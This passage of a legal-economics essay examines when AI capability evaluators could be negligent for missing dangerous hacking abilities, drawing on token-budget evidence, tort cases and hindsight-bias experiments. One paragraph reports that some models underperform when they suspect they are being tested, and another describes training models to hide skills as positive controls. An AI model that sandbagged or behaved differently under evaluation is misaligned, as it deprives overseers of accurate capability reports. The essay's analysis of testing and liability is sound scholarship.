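| TerminalBench (software) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

None of these five benchmarks tests dangerous abilities, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The other two benchmarks are closer to the network test. On 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On the simulated 32-step attack that Mythos Preview was the first to complete, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the remaining two, Mythos Preview levelled off at a high score, and the other seems to have reached the limit of its ability.

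Letting a model submit more than one answer also raised average scores, by 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam from the first submission to the best result. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 9 without it. A network intruder usually finds out whether a step has worked, so a test that withholds this feedback may understate what the model could do in a real attack.

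AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much testing with a limited token budget can understate a model's ability. AISI estimated the length of hacking task that each model completes 80 per cent of the time, measuring length by how long a skilled human would need. For one recent model, the estimate rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million.

A later result for Mythos Preview is less clear. The version AISI first tested failed on the simulation built around industrial control systems, but a newer version solved both of AISI's simulated networks, as McFadyen and colleagues note. The first test may have missed a capability, or the developer may have improved the model between the tests.

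### From success rates to Δd

A court cannot take Δd directly from these results, because the 8 per cent figure is a share of all AISI's tasks, including tasks the model could not do at any budget. The share that a limit of 10 million tokens would have missed must be higher among the tasks the model could do. If a court still used 0.08 for Δd in the network test, the break-even q at h = 0.1 would be 1 in 12, compared with 1 in 30 in the table. That difference matters, but it is much smaller than the hundredfold range that comes from varying h.

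The number of attempts also matters. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent of the time with 50 million. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 23 per cent with five short attempts, 83 per cent with five long ones and 92 per cent with fifty short ones. An evaluator could then choose the cheaper option.

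This only works if short attempts have some chance of success. No model that AISI tested completed the 32-step attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so fifty attempts that each stopped at 2 million would have been almost worthless. AISI also found that the tokens a model needs rise with the time a human would take, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and those may well be the most damaging attacks.

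Fifty attempts may also provide much less information than fifty independent ones would. Kaur gives a standard correction for related trials, which divides their number by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the size of each related group and *ρ* measures how strongly results within a group are correlated. If all fifty attempts use the same tools and *ρ* is 0.1, they carry roughly as much information as eight or nine independent attempts. Kaur treats the correction as approximate, but it shows why a new scaffold may improve detection more than another forty-five runs of the old one. The AISI experiments mostly varied tokens and attempts, so they may understate what a round with better tools would find. AISI and Irregular could not separate the effect of their scaffolds from the models' ability.

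A better way to estimate a test's detection rate is to run it on a model known to have the ability. An evaluator could take a model that has already broken into similar networks, or train one to hide a skill it is known to have, and count how often the test exposes it. Kaur calls such a model a positive control, and writes that laboratories routinely build them but almost never publish how often their tests detect the ability. Kaur's example of a good test detects 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of acceptable ones, but these figures are illustrative, not measured.

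A good result on a positive control may not carry over to the model under test. Some models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, and may underperform. If the model under test does this and the control does not, the measured detection probability will be too high. Repeating the test may not help, since every attempt may fail for the same reason. In the formula, Δd for forty-five more attempts could then be close to zero, and the evaluator would need a different kind of evidence.

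### Evidence for the other inputs

The evaluator can base q partly on what similar models have done, but progress can make such estimates too low. AISI had estimated that the length of hacking task a leading model could handle was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted, and succeeded so often on AISI's longest tasks that it could not tell how much further their abilities went. On Irregular's easy challenges, the success rate rose from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, and on its medium ones it rose from 15 to 30 per cent. An evaluator who assumed in either case that the new model would be only slightly better than the last would have put q too low.

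There is some evidence about m as well. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of tests designed to get around its safeguards against hacking, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. If a developer adds such safeguards because an evaluator found a dangerous ability, detection may avert a good deal of harm. But 91.5 per cent is not a value for m. If an intruder could make ten independent requests, at least one would get through about 59 per cent of the time. And if the developer would have added the same safeguards whatever the evaluator reported, the harm they prevent does not count towards the value of the test.

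The evidence for h is the weakest. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of hacking evaluations, notes that benchmarks give "cyber-capable" a practical meaning but do not estimate the real-world risk from autonomous attacks. Counting past intrusions would help only if investigators could tell which ones depended on a model having an ability that its evaluators had missed.

Irregular's measure of cost per success could at least narrow the range. It divides the cost of all attempts by the number of successes, which approximates what an attacker would expect to pay for one break-in. If that cost were $500 and a successful intrusion could earn $1 million, an evaluator would have little reason to assume that nobody would try. If it were $5 million, h would be low for ordinary criminals, though perhaps not for a hostile government. Token prices tend to fall, so the evaluator should also consider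 what an attack would cost later in the model's life.

This connects h with Δd. A second round that uses a lot of resources might reveal an ability that only an equally well-resourced attack could use, and finding it would be worth less than the gain in detection suggests. One developer's policy addresses this by tying the resources for elicitation to those available to the relevant attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the policy 75 per cent on this point, taking marks off because it didn't explain what resources it assumed attackers had. A stated assumption about attackers would give a court useful evidence of what the evaluator thought h was.

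### The objection that these are guesses

A sceptical judge could object that the formula combines five guesses into a number that should not be treated as knowledge. If q, Δd, m, h and L are each three times too high, their product is 243 times too high. Honest errors will often partly cancel out, but the errors within each opposing expert's estimate will not, because the claimant's expert has a reason to raise every input and the evaluator's expert has a reason to lower every one.

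One reply is to solve for the break-even point, as in the table, rather than insist on a value for every quantity. The court then needs to decide only whether a careful evaluator could have believed that q × h was below 1 in 300. A witness from AISI may be unable to say whether q was 2 per cent or 6 per cent, but may be quite sure that it was above 1 per cent. This approach helps more with the third round than the second, because at h = 0.1 no value of q would justify the third round, so the experts need not argue about q.

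The court can also use ranges, which settle some cases even when they are wide. Suppose the experts agree only that q and h each lie between 1 and 10 per cent. The second round would then prevent an expected loss of between $6,000 and $600,000. Its $200,000 cost falls inside that range, so the court can't tell from the formula whether the evaluator should have run it. The third round would prevent an expected loss of between $600 and $60,000, far less than its $2 million cost, so the evaluator was right to skip it. If the test had instead concerned a pathogen that could cause a loss of $1 trillion, with the other inputs unchanged, a $200,000 second round would have prevented an expected loss of at least $6 million, and the evaluator should have run it.

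Uncertainty about h does not justify using the lowest figure in its range. If h is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.01, its average is 0.055, and the break-even q for the second round is about 1 in 16. That is much closer to the break-even q for the higher value of h (1 in 30) than to the one for the lower value (1 in 3). An evaluator who said "we had no idea how likely harm was" would therefore have given a reason to take the higher value seriously rather than to treat the risk as negligible.

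Averaging works only if someone can say how likely each value is. Economists call a risk ambiguous when its probabilities are unknown. Teitelbaum (2007), in *A Unilateral Accident Model Under Ambiguity*, considers an injurer who does not fully trust any estimate of the risk and may be optimistic or pessimistic. In this model, greater ambiguity generally makes an optimistic injurer take less care and a pessimistic one take more. Neither negligence nor strict liability generally produces the right amount of care, but Teitelbaum's results suggest that negligence is less sensitive to ambiguity. Chakravarty and Kelsey (2016), in *Ambiguity and Accident Law*, likewise find that negligence is likely to do better than strict liability under ambiguity.

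The likely reason is that under strict liability injurers choose how much care to take based on their own beliefs, while under negligence they can avoid liability by meeting the level of care the court has set. An over-optimistic evaluator would then still run the second round if the law clearly required it. But this advantage depends on knowing the required level in advance. An evaluator who has to guess which values a judge will later choose for q and h could be over-optimistic about the judge as easily as about the model.

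A court would also have to decide whose estimate to use. *Efficient liability law*, which compares the same two rules, deals with injurers and victims who hold different statistical models of the same danger. In the network test, the evaluator might have put q at 1 in 1,000 based on its five failures, while a penetration tester hired by the victim might put it at 1 in 10. Under the formula, with h = 0.1, the evaluator would be negligent only on the second figure. The court would have to examine how each of them reached the number, and the evaluator's estimate would look weak if it rested only on attempts that were likely to fail anyway.

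### A duty to find out

The economic literature on information suggests a less demanding use of the formula. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) compares negligence rules that judge only how carefully people acted with rules that also judge whether they first learned enough about the risk. According to the summary in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014), whether people gather the right amount of information depends on the details of the rule. A rule that requires sensible inquiry can lead people to make the right inquiry and take the right care, while other rules may produce too much or too little of either.

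This matters particularly for a developer, because if the law judged a release decision only by what the developer knew, a weak test would be attractive: a null result would make the release look reasonable. A rule that also examined whether the developer had bought a sensible amount of testing would remove much of that advantage. Insurance may weaken the incentive to test again. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that people who can insure themselves may prefer not to learn how dangerous their activity is, even when the information is free. While uninformed, they can insure against both good and bad news, but if they find out first, they have to bear the cost of what they learn.

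Shavell and Louis Kaplow argued in another 1992 article that negligence can also give people too much incentive to gather information, since anyone who meets the standard avoids liability altogether. An evaluator afraid of lawsuits might run so many hacking tests to protect itself that it has no money left to test whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

The evaluator in the network test could sensibly have begun by running a few practice tasks at several budgets to see whether the results were still improving. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" in a similar way, by checking whether a model has stopped solving harder tasks as its budget grows. A hundred attempts at AISI's average price would cost about $1,000. If the results kept improving, the evaluator would have had good reason to think a second round might find something. Flat results would have been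 some evidence for stopping, although McFadyen and colleagues warn that an apparent plateau can come from the test's own limits.

The preliminary check would not have shown whether the second round was worth $200,000, because it provides no evidence about h. But the check cost so little that uncertainty about h hardly matters. If it had only a 1 per cent chance of leading to the discovery of a missed ability, the formula would require it at h = 0.01 whenever q was above about 1 in 30. An evaluator would find it much harder to defend skipping the check than declining to spend $200,000 on the second round.

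## Who must prove what a better test would have found?

An evaluator that skipped a $1,000 check before reporting a null result would have trouble arguing that it took reasonable care. But if intruders later broke into a company's network, the company could still lose its claim against the evaluator, because a claimant must normally prove that proper care would have prevented the harm. Nobody knows what the skipped check would have found, so the outcome may depend on who bears the burden of proof and how far a court will ease it.

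### The gap between carelessness and harm

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) explains that the careless part of the defendant's conduct must be what caused the injury. In the network test example, a victim would first have to show that the intruders used this model. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that AI was involved. A developer that runs the model on its own servers may have logs of what the intruders asked for, but one that has published the model for anyone to download probably has none.

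The victim would then have to prove what the second round would have found, how the developer would have responded, and that the intruders had no alternative. If each point is 75 per cent likely to be true and the points are independent, each is more likely than not, but the chance that all three are true is only 42 per cent.

The standard of proof can also leave a victim able to prove breach but not causation. If the second round of testing had a 20 per cent chance of revealing a missed ability, the Hand formula could easily require it. But the round would probably have found nothing, so the victim could not prove that skipping it caused the harm. An evaluator could carelessly skip every such round and never pay damages.

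### Bolitho's two questions

In *Bolitho*, the family could have won by proving either that Dr Horn would have put a tube into the boy's windpipe if she had come, or that it would have been negligent to leave him without one.

Lord Justice Hobhouse explained the second route in *Joyce v Merton, Sutton and Wandsworth Health Authority* (1996). If the original fault made no difference only because the defendants would have committed another later, the claimant can still succeed by proving that continued proper care would have avoided the injury.

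The closest parallel in the network test is the cheap preliminary check. If the evaluator should have run it, and it would have shown the model still improving as its budget grew, the court would have to decide whether the evaluator would then have paid for the second round. The main witnesses would be the evaluator's own staff, who would have a reason to say no. The court could compare their answer with what they did when other models produced similar results. If it still found that the evaluator would not have paid for the second round, the victim would have to show that no responsible evaluator would have stopped at that point, and the Bolam test and the Bolitho check would apply again.

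The second route helps much less with the developer's decision. Hobhouse was describing further fault by the defendants themselves. If the developer would have released the model whatever the report said, the further fault would be the developer's, and the evaluator could argue that its own carelessness changed nothing. A victim who sued the developer for inadequate testing would be in a better position, because the developer could hardly defend itself by saying it would have ignored a warning.

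Both sides in *Bolitho* also accepted that a tube would have prevented the injury. No one could be as sure that a second round of testing would have prevented harm. The Law Gazette describes two English medical claims that failed because a test would not have helped. In one, the judge held that a test dose would not have revealed, in the time available, any reason to withhold the full injection. In the other, a hospital had not offered a pregnant woman an amniocentesis, a test for abnormalities in the fetus. The judge held that she would have followed her consultant's advice not to have it. An evaluator could similarly argue that the second round would have found nothing, or that the developer would have refused to pay for it.

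### How a court reconstructed a competent audit

*AssetCo v Grant Thornton* shows that judges can sometimes work out in detail what would have happened after a proper inspection. AssetCo's subsidiaries provided fire and rescue services, and its senior managers hid the group's insolvency until it was discovered in 2011. According to Hailsham Chambers' *AssetCo Plc v Grant Thornton UK LLP*, negligent audits for 2009 and 2010 left the company's assets overstated by £120 million. Grant Thornton admitted that careful audits would have exposed the deception, but denied that AssetCo had suffered any loss the firm should pay for.

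AssetCo argued that an earlier discovery would have led to the same rescue two years sooner. It said it would have found new finance, appointed an interim chairman, reached a deal with its creditors and changed its business model. This would have saved about £31 million, most of which it had spent on keeping its subsidiaries going. After a 20-day hearing, the trial judge agreed. He reduced the damages by a quarter for AssetCo's own fault and awarded about £22.4 million.

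Some steps in the rescue depended on other people, so the judge had to assess the chance that they would have cooperated. He put each chance at more than 90 per cent and made no deduction. Grant Thornton argued on appeal that he should have multiplied the chances together. Four independent chances of 90 per cent, for example, come to only 66 per cent. In 2020 the Court of Appeal accepted that a judge should multiply chances that are truly independent, but found that many of these were not. It also allowed the judge to treat a chance above 90 per cent as a certainty. It reduced the award on other grounds, mainly to give credit for about £7.5 million the company had raised by issuing shares. Grant Thornton decided not to take the case further, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Grant Thornton confirms it will not seek permission to appeal* (2020).

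The evidence was unusually good. The deception already existed during the audit, and the auditors admitted that a competent audit would have found it. The rescue had actually happened, so the judge could see who took part and what they did. The interim chairman testified that he would have been available earlier and taken the same steps.

The victim in the network test would have weaker evidence of what the second round would have found, unless the developer had kept the model and another evaluator could repeat the test. It would be easier to show how the developer would have responded. If it withdrew the model within days of the break-in, or had restricted an earlier model after a similar finding, it would probably have acted on a warning. It might also have promised a particular response in its safety framework. Its staff could testify too, though they would want to say they would have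 behaved responsibly.

The Court of Appeal refused damages for one loss, money that a director had taken from the company for himself, even though the failed audits had created the opportunity for it. The judges thought this loss had too little to do with the survival of a business that should have stopped trading in its existing form. By analogy, an evaluator who missed a model's hacking ability might be liable for computer break-ins but not for the model's bad medical advice, even if a better test would have kept it off the market.

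### When the defendant never took the measurement

Courts sometimes make proof easier when the defendant's fault explains why evidence is missing. Thomas Keefe worked as a ship's cook for the Isle of Man Steam Packet Company for more than 20 years and lost some of his hearing. He died before his case came to trial. Manx Radio's *steam packet loses compensation battle* reports that his widow continued the claim and won £3,000 in the Court of Appeal.

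The company had not measured the noise on its ships, and it had disposed of them before the claim began, so no engineer could say how loud the galleys had been. The trial judge therefore found that Keefe had not proved that the noise was excessive. The Court of Appeal reversed that finding in 2010. Lord Justice Longmore wrote that in such circumstances a court should "judge a claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's evidence critically". He added that a defendant whose breach of duty makes it difficult for the claimant to produce evidence risks adverse findings.

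A later case limited the rule. Brian MacKenzie, an electrician, worked at an aluminium factory in Swansea in the 1960s and 1970s, and the factory's owner could produce no noise surveys from that time. An engineer instructed by both sides relied partly on readings taken in 1989 at another aluminium plant, in Newport. He thought it unlikely that MacKenzie had regularly worked in excessive noise, and the trial judge dismissed the claim. In the High Court, Mr Justice Garnham applied *Keefe* and reversed the decision (*Mackenzie v Alcoa Manufacturing (GB) Ltd*, 2019).

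The Court of Appeal then restored it. *Lost in Time* (2019), an article by Keoghs, a law firm that had acted for another defendant in the case, explains that the judge could not conclude from papers missing after some 40 years that nobody had ever done a survey. He was also entitled to rely on the engineer when deciding whether to draw an inference against the factory.

In the network test, the victim could argue that an evaluator who had a duty to run the second round can hardly insist that it would have found nothing. A court might then give more weight to a near miss in the first round, or to the success of similar models with better tools. But the victim would lack the kind of direct evidence that factory workers can give about whether they had to shout to be heard, because nobody saw the model use the better tools. The evaluator could also respond, as the engineer did, with results from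 comparable models that had failed a stronger test.

The main objection is that an evaluator could always have run another test, so a null result would always be suspect. The rule in *Keefe* partly avoids this problem because it applies only if the defendant had a duty to take the measurement. A court would have to decide that the evaluator should have run the second round before holding the omission against the evaluator. Even so, reading very weak evidence generously may be little better than guessing.

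### The pool without a lifeguard

In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), the Supreme Court of California went further and shifted the burden of proof to the defendant. Morris Haft and his five-year-old son, Mark, had drowned in a motel pool in Palm Springs in June 1961. State law required a lifeguard or a sign warning that there was none, and the motel had provided neither. Another guest saw the two playing on rubber rafts and found their bodies at the deep end more than half an hour later. Nobody knew how they had drowned, and the jury had found for the motel.

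The Supreme Court of California ordered a new trial. A lifeguard would have been a witness as well as a rescuer, so by not providing one, the motel had put the Hafts in danger and deprived their family of evidence. The judges did not want the motel to benefit from "the lack of proof inherent in the lifeguardless situation which they have created". The motel would have to prove that its failure to provide a lifeguard had not caused the deaths.

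The judges compared this with *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters fired at the same time and a pellet from one of their guns hit a third man. The court in that case made each hunter prove that he was not responsible. The judges thought the case for shifting the burden of proof was in some ways stronger at the pool, because the lack of a witness was a foreseeable result of having no lifeguard. In *Summers*, the hunters were careless because they fired towards the man, and it was a coincidence that nobody could tell whose pellet hit him.

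This reasoning fits capability tests well, because their purpose is to produce evidence. If a court applied *Haft* to the network test, the evaluator would have to prove that the second round would not have prevented the break-in. That might be as hard for the evaluator as proving the opposite would be for the victim, because neither side has the missing results.

However, the court shifted the burden only after finding that the facts strongly suggested a competent lifeguard would have saved the Hafts. The motel had also broken a safety statute. Advocate Magazine's *The case of the missing evidence* describes such rulings as a narrow exception to the usual rule. In the network test, no statute required the second round, and a 20 per cent chance of detection is far too low to strongly suggest that it would have worked. If both sides accepted that figure, shifting the burden would not help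 the victim, because the evaluator could use the figure to show that the round would probably have found nothing. Shifting the burden would matter most when nobody could estimate the chance of detection.

Some American courts have required less proof. Ramakrishnan discusses *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), in which a ship's captain decided that it was not worth searching for a crew member who had fallen overboard. Nobody had seen the man for more than five hours before the crew noticed he was missing, so a search might well have failed. The court still made the shipowner pay full damages. This is perhaps the closest precedent for a case in which an evaluator decides that a test is not worth running.

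Ramakrishnan uses such cases to answer Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who argues that developers should face strict liability because victims of AI will struggle to prove what further testing would have achieved. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax the rules on causation when they have strong evidence of negligence. Under the heeding presumption, for example, a court assumes that a person would have followed a warning if the defendant had given one. Judge Guido Calabresi went further in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). He held that if conduct was negligent because it increased the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happened, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

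The heeding presumption could help the victim in the network test by letting the court assume that the developer would have acted on a warning. But it would not show that the second round would have given the evaluator anything to warn about. Calabresi's rule could fill that gap too, though Ramakrishnan notes that it may especially favour claimants. An evaluator could reasonably object that almost any break-in is the kind of accident that hacking tests are meant to prevent, even if the missing test would have made very little difference.

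Shifting the burden is easier to justify when an evaluator kept poor records of tests it did run. Plaintiff Magazine's *My dog ate your evidence* says that courts have shifted the burden where a defendant's bad record-keeping made part of a claim hard to prove, and cites *Amaral v. Cintas* (2008). An evaluator who deleted the records of its five attempts would have destroyed existing evidence and saved very little by doing so. It would have weak grounds to object if a court assumed that those records contained signs of the missed ability.

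### Paying for a lost chance

Another solution is to award damages in proportion to the chance that proper care would have prevented the harm. Suppose five evaluators each test a different model that has the ability, and each carelessly skips a second round of testing that had a 20 per cent chance of detecting it. Intruders then use each model to do $10 million of damage. If every developer would have acted on a warning and the intruders had no other model to use, the second rounds would have prevented one break-in on average.

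Under the ordinary rule, none of the evaluators would pay anything, because each could show that its missing round would probably have failed. If the court placed the burden of proof on them and nobody could estimate the chance that the round would have succeeded, they might have to pay the full $50 million. Under proportional damages, each would pay $2 million, for a total of $10 million, which is the harm that careful testing would have prevented on average.

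English law allows this method for some financial losses that depend on how another person would have acted, as in *AssetCo*. If a court found that the second round would probably have revealed the ability, it might award damages in proportion to the chance that the developer's response would have prevented the loss. With a 60 per cent chance that the developer would have restricted the model and a 50 per cent chance that the intruders had no substitute, the victim would receive 30 per cent of its loss. The victim would still need to prove that the evaluator owed it a duty of care.

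The courts have been less willing to do this for physical injury. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay reduced a cancer patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42 to 25 per cent. The House of Lords rejected the patient's claim by three to two, because even prompt treatment would probably not have cured him. Many American states allow such claims against doctors. The difference could matter a great deal if an evaluator missed a model's ability to help someone make a pathogen.

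Proportional damages seem fair across many cases but give the wrong amount in almost every one. In the example, four of the five victims receive $2 million although testing would not have helped them, and the other receives only a fifth of what it lost. The method also requires a figure for the probability of detection, which evaluators seldom have. A court might have to rely on a rough range, such as 5 to 40 per cent, and damages at the top of that range would be eight times those at the bottom.

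### Liability for leaving people without evidence

The legal scholars Ariel Porat and Alex Stein have proposed treating lost evidence as a harm in itself, which they call evidential damage. Under their theory, if a defendant wrongfully damages someone's ability to prove a claim, a court could shift the burden of proof or award compensation for the lost evidence.

In the network test, this theory would let the victim claim for the missing results without proving that they would have shown a dangerous model. The lack of results may also have weakened the victim's claim against the developer, who could say that it had no reason to know of the danger. But the evaluator promised to inform the developer, not to create evidence for strangers to use in court. The theory is therefore stronger against an evaluator who destroys its records than against one who never ran a further test. The court would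 also face the same uncertainty when calculating damages, because valuing the missing results requires estimating what they were likely to show.

Margaret Berger, a scholar of evidence law, made a more radical proposal for toxic substance cases in *Eliminating General Causation* (1997). She wanted to base liability on the failure to develop and share important information about risks, and to stop requiring victims to prove that the substance could cause a disease like theirs. Victims often cannot prove this because the manufacturer never studied the question. Ramakrishnan cites her explanation of why a company may rationally decide that testing and disclosure are not in its interest.

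A similar rule would remove much of the advantage of a weak capability test, because the evaluator could not argue that nobody knows what a better one would have found. But it would sometimes make careless evaluators pay for harm they could not have prevented. The rule also makes more sense for manufacturers than for evaluators. A manufacturer profits from its product for years and can study it for as long as it likes, while the evaluator in the network test had two weeks and a fixed contract. The rule would be easier to justify against a developer who had refused to pay for proper tests.

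### Does the threat of liability discourage testing?

Ramakrishnan supports negligence liability for AI developers, but he warns that it may discourage them from investigating risks. A developer that discovers a danger creates evidence that victims can use to prove causation. The discovery also shows that the developer knew about the danger, which may expose it to punitive damages. Companies that make cars or chemicals have the same incentive, but their regulators can require tests or disclosures. The ALI Adviser's summary of the article describes tort liability as "actively perverse" in some respects, because society relies heavily on AI developers to discover the risks of their own models.

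Developers also have an incentive to test. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly before release. A developer that had run no tests could not have made that defence. Ramakrishnan accepts that a record of careful investigation can help a company, but thinks it also gives the claimant's lawyers more to attack. He argues from incentives and experience with other products, and does not measure how often AI developers have avoided tests for this reason.

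The argument applies differently to evaluators. An evaluator that finds a dangerous ability and reports it clearly can't be accused of missing it. Most of an evaluator's legal risk comes from reports that it found nothing, so liability should encourage it to look harder. But evaluators might also raise too many alarms, refuse to test for the most dangerous abilities, or qualify their reports so heavily that they no longer help anyone decide whether to release a model.

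Liability could also discourage an evaluator from keeping good records, since a record of a near miss would help a claimant. The rules on missing evidence can counter this by letting a court treat a missing record as a reason to believe the claimant, so that an evaluator gains little by not keeping it. The same reasoning applies to developers, and it is one of the better arguments for easing the claimant's burden of proof when a defendant chose not to find something out.

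A developer that would rather not know about a danger can still use its contract to limit what evaluators find, by paying for two weeks of testing instead of two months, or by withholding the version of the model with its safeguards off. Ramakrishnan notes that many of the leading independent testing organisations were founded by former staff of the AI companies. He suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that negligently causes harm without having hired competent, credibly independent evaluators to look for such risks. This would give developers a reason to buy tests, though courts would still have to decide whether the evaluators had been competent. He doubts that changes to liability alone can solve the problem, and argues that the law must also require developers to investigate risks before anyone is harmed.

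### When nobody suffers harm

If no intruder ever uses the model, a negligence claim against the evaluator will fail because nobody has suffered damage, even though the evaluator may have been just as careless. Van der Merwe and colleagues contrast damages, which courts award only after harm, with safety rules and penalties that can apply without it. When there is no harm, the standard of care can have legal force only through the evaluator's contract, professional discipline or removal from a register.

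A client can sue for breach of contract without proving a loss, although it will usually recover only a nominal sum. English law generally implies a promise of reasonable care into contracts for services. The contract could also let the client withhold payment or demand a retest at the evaluator's expense. But a developer has little reason to complain about a null result that allows it to release its product. A government that commissions tests would be more likely to enforce such a term, because it wants to know about the danger and does not profit from the release.

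Professional bodies can discipline doctors and solicitors for bad work even if nobody was harmed. AI evaluators are not licensed, and those who test only capabilities would probably fall outside California's register of AI auditors.

A similar register for capability evaluators would avoid the problem of causation. Its officials would need to decide only whether a careful evaluator would have run the second round, not what the round would have found or how the developer would have reacted. They could also test evaluators before any break-in by giving them a model with a hidden ability that the officials know about and checking who finds it. However, an evaluator who recognised the exercise might work harder than usual.

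## Do people judging care follow custom, cost or hindsight?

A victim who can prove causation still has to persuade a judge or jury that the evaluator was careless. Whichever standard applies, the judge or jury must assess the test as it looked when the evaluator signed the report, even though they know that a break-in followed. Experiments suggest that people find this very hard, and that common practice influences jurors more than cost does. Most of the experiments concern floods, ships, farms or audits, so they are only indirect evidence about AI testing.

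### A flood judged before and after

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked 76 Stanford students about a drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge all winter and raise it if ice or debris dammed the river. A flood would do $1 million of damage, so under the Hand formula the city needed the operator only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 per cent. The students listened to about half an hour of recorded evidence. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, but had never risen as high as the new bridge.

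Twenty-five students acted as members of a planning committee and decided whether to hire the operator. The other 51 acted as jurors after a flood had damaged a bakery, and decided whether the city should have hired one. The judge in the recording told the jurors to use only what the city had known at the time. Of the committee members, 24 per cent would have hired the operator, but 57 per cent of the jurors held the city liable for not hiring one.

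About half of the jurors also heard a warning about hindsight and an instruction to imagine how events might have turned out differently. This made almost no difference, as 56 per cent of them held the city liable, compared with 58 per cent of the other jurors. Kamin and Rachlinski note that earlier remedies had worked somewhat better when people had to state reasons for other possible outcomes instead of just thinking about them.

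The study was small, and the students decided alone, without hearing who had the burden of proof. The probability estimates are also a little suspicious. Jurors who held the city liable put the yearly chance of a flood at about 18 per cent on average, and committee members who wanted an operator put it at about 16 per cent. Some students may have chosen a side first and then picked a number above or below 10 per cent to match. Jurors might do the same if a court asked them to estimate the chance that a model could break into a network.

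### Ships, therapists and auditors

Other experiments have found similar effects. *The Nature of Reasonableness* (Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) describes one from 1996 in which mock jurors evaluated therapists' assessments of whether a patient was dangerous. The therapist was called negligent by 24 per cent of jurors told that the patient had become violent, 6 per cent of those told that the patient had not, and 9 per cent of those not told the outcome.

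Hindsight bias and outcome bias could each affect how people judge care after something goes wrong. Hindsight bias makes an event seem to have been more likely than it looked beforehand. Outcome bias makes a decision seem worse because it turned out badly, even if people's estimate of the odds hasn't changed. Better evidence about the odds might reduce hindsight bias, but it would not help much with outcome bias.

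In *Reasonableness on the Clapham Omnibus*, Kneer (2022) tried to separate custom, cost and hindsight, starting with a modern version of *T.J. Hooper*. A businessman buys five cargo ships and has their safety systems serviced every six months, the second-cheapest of four plans. The 151 American participants rated the reasonableness of his choice out of 7. The average was 5.2 among those who read that 15 months had passed without an incident, and 4.0 among those who read that a system had failed and a ship had sunk, spilling its oil.

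In a second experiment, 148 people rated the plan before and after learning what happened. Ratings fell from 5.4 to 4.1 among those who read about the wreck, and rose from 5.1 to 5.4 among those who read that all had gone well. Rating the plan beforehand did not reduce the effect of the outcome.

Kneer concludes that these people were not making a mistake. He thinks the ordinary idea of reasonableness includes how things turn out, and that the law rests on a false assumption that jurors share its narrower idea. The second experiment alone does not prove this, because a biased person could change their mind too, and people might have learned from the wreck that six months was too long between services. Kneer therefore ran a third experiment, about a drug that might damage the liver, in which he stated the risk. He concludes that hindsight bias does not explain the effect. If he is right, judges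 would need to tell jurors to disregard the outcome, as well as help them with the probabilities.

Professional judges may be harsh too. *Evaluation of auditor decisions* (Anderson, Lowe and Reckers, 1993) compared 65 American judges with 58 auditors from a large accounting firm and found that the judges rated auditors' performance significantly lower. Judges may simply expect more from an audit than auditors think they have promised, so hindsight need not explain the difference. But *The influence of outcome knowledge on judges and jurors' evaluations* (Lowe and Reckers, 2006) reviewed the research on audit cases and described the effects of knowing the outcome as robust.

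A bad outcome may also change the standard that jurors apply. *Juror decision-making in professional liability cases*, a dissertation on audit lawsuits, argues that professional standards are always open to interpretation, so jurors who know about a failure may read them more strictly. Evaluators are especially vulnerable to this because their field has not settled how much testing is enough. Jurors who know about a break-in might read "best practices" as requiring fifty test attempts, even if five would have seemed enough beforehand.

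### When the outcome is fair evidence

Learning from an outcome can be rational. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that the fact that something happened can be evidence of how likely it was, and that courts have treated such evidence inconsistently.

The evaluator in the earlier example could not choose between a 10 per cent and a 1 per cent chance that a missed ability would cause harm, which average 5.5 per cent. Once intruders have used the model, the 10 per cent figure becomes ten times as likely as the 1 per cent figure, and the average rises to about 9.2 per cent. If the model had a 5 per cent chance of having the ability, and the earlier invented figures for the second round still apply, that round would have prevented an expected loss of $165,000 at the 5.5 per cent average and about $275,000 at 9.2 per cent. The round cost $200,000, which is more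 than the expected loss calculated before the break-in but less than the one calculated after it.

The evaluator could not have calculated the second average before signing the report, even though it may well be more accurate. A court could still use the break-in as a reason to check whether the evaluator had overlooked evidence available at the time, such as practice runs that nearly succeeded.

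### Custom against cost

Jaeger (2021), in *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, tested whether jurors pay more attention to common practice or to cost. He asked 99 Americans to decide four cases in which a company had omitted a precaution and someone was injured. In one, a haulage firm had not bought trucks with reinforced sides, and a man was burned in a crash. Jaeger told participants that either 90 or 10 per cent of similar companies would have taken the precaution, and that the precaution cost either half or one and a half times as much as the harm it could be expected to prevent.

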